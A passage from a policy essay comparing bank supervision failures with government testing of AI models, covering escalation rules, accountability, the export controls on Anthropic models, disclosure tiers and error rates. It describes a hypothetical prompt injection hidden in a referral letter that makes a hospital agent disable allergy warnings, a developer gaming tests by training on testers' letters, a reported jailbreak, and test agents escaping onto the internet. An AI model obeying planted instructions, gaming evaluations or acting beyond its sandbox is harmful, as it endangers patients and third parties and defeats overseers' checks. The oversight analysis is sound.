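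The pseudonymous bank regulation writer bankregblog had made a similar point in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), arguing that the policy shift alone could not explain the search for consensus. Barr also conceded in his own report that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", as ABA Banking Journal's *Post-mortem reports on bank failures highlight supervisory missteps, call for changes* (2023) noted. But that concession is about the bank's collapse, and policy may still have slowed the examiners down.

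Starling's conclusion warrants caution. Campbell (2026) reports in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the Fed did not release the full report with the announcement, and that the preliminary version mainly assesses three earlier government reviews. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have close ties to Quarles and that Bowman had voted for his 2019 changes.

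The two explanations are compatible. Pressure from Quarles's time could have shaped examiners' habits after he left, and some staff did say they needed more evidence than before. But people who already feared being wrong would have responded quickly to such pressure. Policy was probably a contributing cause rather than the main one.

### Deference at the New York Fed

Supervisors already feared being wrong before 2018. In late spring 2009, William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study how its supervisors had dealt with risk before the financial crisis, according to Beim's Senate testimony (Beim, 2014).

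Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with New York Fed staff. They described colleagues who deferred to the banks they supervised and were reluctant to give an opinion before they knew what their superiors thought. They also said warnings were discussed so many times that they were weakened. One employee said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring examiners who were willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

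The interviews can't show how common any of this was, and people looking back on a crisis may remember their doubts as clearer than they were. Still, Beim described much the same behaviour in New York that the Fed's reviewers found in San Francisco 14 years later.

More legal authority doesn't necessarily make supervisors act on the problems they find. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them as its concerns grew, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. FINMA later argued that its powers needed strengthening, so the case is not purely about willingness to act.

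### Two studies of bank examiners

Individual bank failures can mislead, because people rarely write long reports about banks that examiners saved. Economists have looked for situations in which many banks got a different examiner, or fewer examiners, for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compares the ratings that state and federal examiners give the same banks. Many American banks with state charters alternate between the two, typically every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule fixed in advance. If ratings across thousands of banks tend to drop when federal examiners arrive and recover when state examiners return, the examiners are the likely explanation, though a worse federal rating at any one bank could mean that the bank had deteriorated.

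Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The same banks reported worse loans, lower returns and higher capital ratios under federal supervision. More banks failed where state examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones. The researchers attributed the leniency to state examiners' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. They found no sign that examiners' hopes of a job at a bank explained it.

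This is strong evidence that two qualified examiners can judge the same institution differently, and testers who grade an AI model's weaknesses probably differ too. It is no reason to assume that either American or British testers are stricter. No one can repeat the study for AI yet, because testing bodies don't take turns on a fixed schedule and have examined too few models.

In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied a sudden loss of supervisors. In 1983 the federal office that supervised savings banks in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff went with it, and the number of examinations fell from 261 to 173 in a year. Savings banks in the district then took more risks and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere. The Texas oil and property boom of those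 years is an obvious rival explanation, but Kandrac and Schlusche concluded that local economic conditions could not account for the difference.

Their study shows that supervision can restrain firms, and that losing experienced staff can be expensive even when the law stays the same. A government that let its AI testing body lose three-quarters of its staff should expect some effect on developers. The size of that effect could be very different, because the supervisors in Dallas had legal powers that the US and British testing bodies lack, and the savings banks could gamble with government-insured deposits. The staff who left had both found problems and enforced the rules, so the study can't separate the effects of losing each kind of work.

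### Rules that make inaction visible

Neither study tested a rule for escalating findings. The rules below are inferences from what went wrong in San Francisco and New York, adapted to a body that tests AI models.

The tester who finds a weakness grades its severity against published criteria. A colleague also grades it, without seeing the first grade. If they disagree, the higher grade stands until someone resolves the disagreement in writing.

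**Deadline.** Each grade has a time limit for the developer's reply, which starts when the testing body reports the weakness.

If the developer replies late or rejects the advice, the finding automatically goes to more senior people at both the testing body and the developer. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank needed agreement to escalate. Under this rule, an official who wanted to prevent escalation would have to sign a statement giving the reason.

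A named person at the developer must accept or reject the testing body's advice in writing. If the testing body has power over release, a named official must also sign its decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose similar records for decisions inside AI companies. They also propose an escalation path, with time limits, from a senior manager to the board and then to an independent body.

The lead tester for each developer changes every two years, which makes it harder for the developer to win the tester over. But a new lead may defer to the previous lead's grades, as SVB's new supervisory team did with the old team's rating. New leads should therefore regrade every open finding before they see the earlier grades.

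| Grade | Test | Written reply due | If the reply is late or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The weakness could kill people or stop an essential service | 2 working days | Goes to the head of the testing body and the developer's chief executive |
| Serious | An ordinary user can get past a safeguard against a listed danger | 10 working days | Goes to the head of testing and the developer's head of safety |
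| Minor | The harm is limited or needs unusual conditions | 60 days | The lead tester reviews it |

The time limits are only examples. A body that tests models 30 days before launch needs short ones, at least for the worst findings.

### One finding under both kinds of body

Suppose Birch, the invented developer that sells agents to hospitals, plans to launch a new agent on Monday 15 March 2027. The agent reads referral letters and prepares prescriptions. On 1 March a tester hides an instruction to switch off allergy warnings in one of these letters. The agent obeys in 14 of 20 attempts. Both testers grade the weakness critical, and the testing body tells Birch the same day.

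On 3 March, Birch's head of product rejects the advice. He writes that hospitals' email filters will catch such letters. The finding goes automatically to Birch's chief executive, who has until 8 March to decide.

If the testing body can only advise, the chief executive can sign a second rejection and launch on schedule. The body can warn the health regulator, if its agreement with Birch allows that, and announce that a critical finding remains open without explaining the attack. Some hospitals might then wait before installing the agent. If a patient later has an allergic reaction, investigators will know who saw the warning and why they dismissed it. All of this depends on Birch having agreed to the rules. If Birch never replies, the testing body can only record that it didn't respond.

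A body with power over release could put the launch on hold on 1 March. The head of product's rejection would then go to a named official as well as to Birch's chief executive. The official would have until 10 March to lift the hold, keep it, or allow a limited launch. She would let Birch launch on 15 March on condition that the agent can't read letters. If she missed her deadline instead, the hold would continue and her superior would have five days to decide. Unlike under the American AI Security Act, Birch would not gain from her delay, but it would not have to wait indefinitely.

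A week after the launch, Birch submits a fix. Testers send 40 new letters with hidden instructions, and none of them works. Even a supervisor with full authority needs a larger test than this to know whether to close the finding. If each letter had a 7% chance of success, testers would still see 40 failures in a row about one time in 20, and an attacker could send hundreds of letters. If 300 varied letters all failed, the official could be reasonably confident that the success rate was below about 1%, at least for attacks like the ones the testers tried.

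SVB also shows why the developer shouldn't decide when a problem has been resolved. In April 2022 the bank was over its own limit for interest rate risk. It dealt with the breach by changing the assumptions in its model, which left the risk in place. Birch could do something similar by teaching its agent to recognise the testers' 20 original letters.

### Could escalation make testers write milder findings?

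A tester who knows that rating a weakness "critical" will trigger a call with a chief executive within two days may rate it "serious" instead. She might not record it at all and just mention it to an engineer at the developer. The testing body would then have few overdue findings but know less about the weaknesses its testers had found.

Federal Reserve examiners felt they needed more evidence before they issued a formal finding, and for years they dealt with Silicon Valley Bank's interest rate weaknesses through informal advice. They did so even though formal findings did not automatically lead to stronger action. If findings had carried more consequences, some examiners might have been even more reluctant to issue them.

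But escalation could also have the opposite effect. The people Beim interviewed were afraid to confront their superiors. Under an automatic rule, a junior tester doesn't have to persuade anyone to escalate a problem, and the developer can blame the rule instead of her. She only has to describe the problem accurately, and a colleague's separate grade gives her some support.

Since Starling's review, the Fed has adopted a milder version, in which senior supervisors receive monthly reports of examiners' unresolved concerns. Monthly reporting may be frequent enough for bank supervision, but it would be too slow for an AI testing body with 30 days before launch.

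A testing body could reduce the risk that testers soften their findings by requiring them to log informal advice, having outsiders check a sample of the raw results, and promising that nobody will suffer for a grade that was reasonable when they gave it. Limiting automatic escalation to critical findings for the first year would be sensible, because the head of the body would soon stop reading the findings if every small weakness reached her.

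### What the records could settle

For each finding, a testing body should record every grade proposed, who changed the grade, and the dates when it reported the weakness, received a reply and closed the finding. It should also record the evidence for closing the finding and whether the developer released the model in the meantime.

The age of the critical findings would be more informative than the total number of open findings, which would reveal little. SVB's 31 open findings were a sign of trouble, but a careful team will also find more problems. Counts can also change because definitions do. Two other US bank regulators have finalised new standards for such findings, according to *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026), so their later totals may not be comparable with earlier ones.

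Blind grading could test the objection that automatic escalation leads testers to grade findings more mildly. Suppose that in the year before automatic escalation, testers grade 30 findings critical, and an outside panel that sees only the raw results grades 32 critical. The next year, the testers grade 12 critical and the panel 31. Critical weaknesses would be about as common as before, but the testers would have become more reluctant to call them critical. If both numbers fell to 12, the models would probably have improved.

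A similar comparison would show whether a testing body mainly needs better tests or more willingness and authority to act. Suppose outsiders discover 40 critical weaknesses in models during the year after launch. Investigators could check whether the testing body had already recorded each one. If testers had missed 30 of them, the government should fund better tests next. If testers had recorded 30 and graded them correctly, but nobody had fixed them, better tests would have made little difference. Investigators should count separately any weaknesses that testers found but graded too low, as examiners did with SVB's interest rate risk, because those call for better judgement about test results.

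## To whom the testing body answers

Records of findings and overdue replies do little good unless somebody outside the testing body can read and act on them. Deciding who that should be is hard because testers have good reasons to keep much of their work secret.

Suppose testers give a model 100 tasks to find out whether it can attack a water plant. If they publish the tasks, developers can train the next model to refuse those requests, and it may still help with similar ones. If they publish the model's best answers, attackers get working instructions. But if they publish neither, outsiders have to trust them, and can't tell whether a typing error made a dozen of the tasks impossible or the testers went easy on one company.

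These are reasons to hide the tasks and the answers, but not the procedure: how the body picks models, how long it has, who signs the decision and how a developer can object. The case for hiding the pass mark is mixed. A developer could use it to aim for a score just below the danger level, but can hardly contest a decision without knowing it.

### What each channel can see and change

| Channel | What people using it can see | What they can change |
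|---|---|---|
| Reports to the legislature | What the law makes the body report, plus what committees can demand; secrets only in closed session | The body's powers, duties and budget, but rarely a single finding |
| Public audit | Files, spending and procedures, usually long afterwards | Nothing directly; auditors make recommendations |
| Courts | The documents behind a decision that somebody challenges | They can cancel the decision or send it back |
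| Appeals by developers | The results for the developer's own model | The finding or the restriction |
| Published reasons | Whatever the body chooses or has to print | Nothing directly, but every other channel works better |
| Complaints by affected people | Harm that happened after release | They can prompt a new test, if the body has to reply |

Of those who oversee a testing body, legislators have the most power but usually see the least detail. British civil servants give evidence to committees of MPs on behalf of their ministers, so MPs may hear the minister's view of a finding instead of the tester's. When members of Congress asked why the US centre had stopped publishing its reports, they could not cite a founding statute that required publication.

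Auditors can read the files and check whether the testers gave every developer the same number of days, but they are less able to judge whether a test was any good. The US Government Accountability Office has also long struggled to get records from intelligence agencies, and one of them, the NSA, decides which models the June executive order covers.

A judge can force officials to produce their reasons. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) decided Anthropic's separate case against the Department of War, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. The government had to hand over its record, and the judge found that its whole rationale was in one four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including that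 officials had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising them. The ruling came six months after the first sanctions.

Courts and appeals are biased, however, because only people with a grievance use them. A developer will contest a finding that its model is dangerous, as MetLife contested its designation, but no developer will appeal when its dangerous model passes. If appeals are the only check on testers, testers will learn that they get into trouble only for being too strict.

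Complaints can correct some of this, since the people harmed by an overly lenient decision are often the first to know about the mistake. In Britain they could ask their MP to refer a complaint to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by government departments. The ombudsman can recommend a remedy, but ministers can refuse it. The US government has no general equivalent.

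A testing body that only publishes its reasons is answerable but not accountable, in the terms Rosenbacke and colleagues use, because publishing them need not lead to any consequences. But the other channels can do little without published reasons.

### The testing framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official told Reuters that the administration had finished designing the voluntary cyber tests that the president ordered in June. The official did not immediately explain which measures the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

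The framework was still confidential five weeks later. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, published on 10 September, reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results or say whether a company had taken part. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, and called the process "productive". The public therefore learned of that review from the company being tested, and a company with a worse experience could keep quiet.

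Outsiders have tried to get the framework released by request and by lawsuit. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the White House to publish it, and the center's Tim Harper argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government responded promptly with 132 pages, with nearly everything blacked out. The pages revealed little more than that two of the president's technology advisers had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead lawyer said it would continue the case.

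A judge in a case like this can examine whether each redaction is lawful and order the government to release a page, but can't improve a bad framework.

The administration has a fair argument for keeping the benchmark secret, because a foreign intelligence service would learn from it what the NSA considers a serious attack. That argument does not apply to the deadlines, the conflict-of-interest rules or the list of models that have been through the process.

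### The controls on Anthropic's models

Testing had a much more direct consequence in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's letter of 12 June required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Officials did not order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone, but the company disabled both models for all customers because it could not reliably check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called this the "net effect" of the order.

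#### The reasons

Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, officials had apparently described a jailbreak to the company, but only verbally. Commerce normally keeps such letters private, and the public first saw this one when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

The letter did name two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce nevertheless restricted foreigners from every country, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce's use of export law was also new, since it had previously advised companies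 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export.

Officials gave fuller explanations afterwards, mostly outside any formal process:

- David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that a jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets this account beside Anthropic's, in which the jailbreak revealed a handful of minor flaws that other public models could also find.
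- An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.
- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

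All three could be true. But S&P Global (2026) reported that when a congresswoman asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this kind of assessment was the job of the US testing centre. The centre has published no such assessment. Anthropic says the US government also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch on 9 June. If the centre changed its mind within three days, its reasons would be worth reading. If it didn't, Kessler's answer doesn't explain how the department reached its decision.

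#### The appeal

Anthropic had three formal options, and none of them was promising.

It could apply for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review such applications, but Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review before the letter.

It could ask for reconsideration. Under BIS's *Part 756*, a person "directly and adversely affected" by one of the bureau's actions can appeal to the under secretary. That was Kessler, whose superior, the commerce secretary, had signed the letter. The rule excludes several kinds of action, including new regulations, so the government might have argued that the rule didn't apply.

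Anthropic could also have sued the Department of Commerce. However, the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that let judges strike down arbitrary decisions. Anthropic had used that act successfully against the Department of War. Against Commerce, it would probably have had to show that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, which is harder.

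A customer, Legion LegalTech, a startup with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. It dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to the startup's lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on the question.

Negotiation got the controls lifted. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Negotiation was faster than a lawsuit, but it set no precedent that another company could rely on.

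Kessler also told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June executive order. A developer could therefore face controls for departing from the voluntary framework, which the public can't read.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes a process that would fix most of these problems. The government would have to prove its case. To keep a restriction in place, it would need a written decision and an independently validated finding. Orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines, and courts would review the outcome. Under rules like these, Commerce could still have acted within hours on 12 June, but it would soon have had to show its evidence to someone outside the department.

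### The Federal Reserve's secret models

The Federal Reserve's stress test is the closest precedent for a government test with secret contents. Each year the Fed published the hypothetical recession it used but not the full models that estimated each bank's losses, so a bank could not reproduce its own result.

The Fed gave two main reasons for not fully disclosing its stress-test models. A bank that knew the models could buy assets whose risks the models underestimated, and so appear safer than it was. If every bank copied the Fed's models for its own planning, they would all miss the same dangers. A small council of outside academics began reviewing the models in 2012 as a partial check.

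Banks complained that their stress-test results varied from year to year for reasons they couldn't see. They also argued that the Fed's models worked as binding rules, which US agencies normally have to publish in draft for comment. On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comment on its models. The next day the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio groups sued the Fed in a federal court in Ohio. They asked the court to make the Fed design the tests in public, not to abolish them.

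The court put the case on hold while the Fed worked on its changes. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models in detail and to take comments on them and on each year's scenario. In February 2026 it froze the test-based part of banks' capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first. By then the banks had won most of what they wanted, and no judge had ruled on whether the secrecy was legal.

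Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the October proposal and warned that it would weaken the tests. An earlier case gives him some support. The US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, published its stress test in full. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), by Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, found that the regulator then left the model unchanged for as long as the rule was in force, and assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008. A test written into a public rule is slow to change, though publication alone didn't cause the takeovers.

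AI testers have a stronger case for secrecy than the Fed had. A bank that wants to exploit a published stress-test model must buy different assets, whereas a developer can simply train on published questions. The banks' complaint about secrecy applies fully to AI testing only when a result has consequences, as it would under a law that let officials block a release. Even then, testers could publish old tasks after replacing them and let a few outside experts examine the current ones.

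### Disclosure in tiers

Nguyen and colleagues recommend three tiers of disclosure: public ratings, findings kept confidential between the testers and the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They advise setting up the tiers on the first day, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits.

For a model that can write a working attack on a water plant, the tiers might look like this.

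| Tier | Who can read it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The version tested, the dates, a rating for each danger, what the testers left out, and whether a serious finding remains open |
| Confidential | The developer, the auditor and any regulator with a right to see results | The weakness, how to reproduce it and the developer's reply |
| Classified | Officials, auditors and legislators with security clearance | The attack itself and any intelligence behind the test |

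Kalkar and colleagues want every verification record to name the parts of a system that evaluators did not review and explain how those gaps limit the conclusion. Without that list, a reader could take a good cyber rating as evidence about biological risk.

The obvious abuse is to move an embarrassing finding to a more secret tier. Two rules that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for decisions inside AI companies would help prevent this. Officials could classify a record's contents but never its existence, and they would have to give a reason and an end date for anything they withheld. If the public page read "one serious finding, withheld until 1 June while the developer repairs it", journalists would know when to ask again. An auditor with clearance could also read a sample of the withheld findings each year and report how many belonged in a lower tier.

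Developers can also abuse confidentiality by calling every weakness a trade secret. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing findings have already strained the new arrangements for evaluators inside AI companies. The testing body should therefore decide the tier after hearing the developer's objections.

### Who pays when a test hurts someone

Testers can cause harm themselves. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions online during one of its tests. It is not obvious who would be liable if such a test caused damage.

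Suppose an agent in a British government test gets out onto the internet, guesses a password and locks a dental clinic out of its appointment system for a day. The clinic loses £8,000.

The government is the most likely defendant. The institute is part of a government department, and under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 people can sue the government for the negligence of its staff. The clinic would have to show that the institute owed it a duty of care and was careless, for example because nobody was watching the agent's connection. English courts are reluctant to award damages for negligence when a claimant has lost income but suffered no injury or property damage.

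The tester probably committed no crime. The main offences in Britain's Computer Misuse Act require a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and this tester didn't know the agent had got out.

The developer could share the blame if it knew that the model tended to escape and didn't warn anyone. But it supplied the model for this kind of test, possibly with safeguards switched off at the testers' request. Its agreement with the institute may settle which of them pays, though the clinic never signed that agreement and may not be allowed to read it.

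An American clinic would have an even harder time. In 2017 a US appeals court dismissed an American's claim that Ethiopia's government had hacked his computer in Maryland. It held that Ethiopia was immune because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. By that reasoning, a clinic in Ohio might have to sue in London. If the US centre ran the test, the clinic could sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the government could argue that giving the agent internet access was a policy choice, and the act excludes claims based on policy choices. The act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

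All of this assumes that the clinic knows a government test caused the problem. A testing body should therefore have to notify everyone affected within a few days. An outside investigator should write the report, because a body that investigates itself can choose what to leave out. The government could then compensate people without making them prove negligence, as companies that run clinical trials in Britain commonly promise to do for volunteers. The case for such compensation is stronger in AI testing because the clinic, unlike those volunteers, never agreed to take part.

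### Counting misses and false alarms

Ordinary errors are less dramatic than an escaped agent but probably matter more. Suppose a body tests 20 models in a year, and two of them are really dangerous. Its test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. These are the average results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Safe | 1.8 | 16.2 | 18 |
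| Total | 3.4 | 16.6 | 20 |

More than half of the flagged models (1.8 out of 3.4) are safe, even though the test is right about most safe models and most dangerous ones. Safe models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. A developer could truthfully tell a newspaper that most of the body's warnings are wrong.

The test misses an average of 0.4 dangerous models a year, which is small by comparison. But if its errors on the two dangerous models are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%.

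A body that published only one kind of error could make itself look better by making more of the other kind. Suppose it raised the score at which it flags a model, so that it wrongly flagged only 2% of safe models but caught only half of the dangerous ones. False alarms would fall from 1.8 a year to about 0.4, and misses would rise from 0.4 to 1. If the annual report covered only false alarms, the test would seem to have improved. A body that published only misses could cut them to zero by flagging all 20 models. Readers need both numbers to tell whether the test improved or the testers just became more lenient or more strict.

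False alarms are easier to count than missed dangers because developers want to find them. The developer of a flagged model will pay experts to show that it is safe, and the testers can repeat the test. Once a cleared model goes on sale, nobody has much reason to re-examine it. The testing body learns of a miss only if someone discovers the danger, reports it and connects it with the earlier test, and a criminal who finds the model useful will not report it.

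People may also disagree about what counts as a miss. British and American testers both examined Fable 5 before release, and three days after the launch the US government treated the model as a threat to national security. Sacks says the testers missed a serious weakness, while Anthropic says they were right, because the jailbreak gave users little that they couldn't get elsewhere. A testing body that hadn't defined "dangerous" in advance could count the case as a miss or as a correct result.

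Testing bodies miss some dangers because of the limits of testing in general. A model that is harmless in the test can still be dangerous in a setting that nobody tried. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to groups of agents working together.

A year without known misses is weak evidence that the test works. Suppose the body tests two dangerous models a year, the test has an 80% chance of catching each one, and outsiders discover half of the misses. Each dangerous model then has a 10% chance of becoming a known miss, and the body will report no misses in 81% of years. If the test caught only half of the dangerous models, the body would still report no misses in 56% of years.

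The body could do better by keeping every cleared model and retesting it a year later with improved methods. Retesting only a sample would cost less but reveal little. If the body retested a quarter of the cleared models, it would find a miss, meaning a model it should not have cleared, about once in ten years, even if the second test were perfect. It should retest all of them, or at least the most capable, and publish both how many it retested and how many misses it found.
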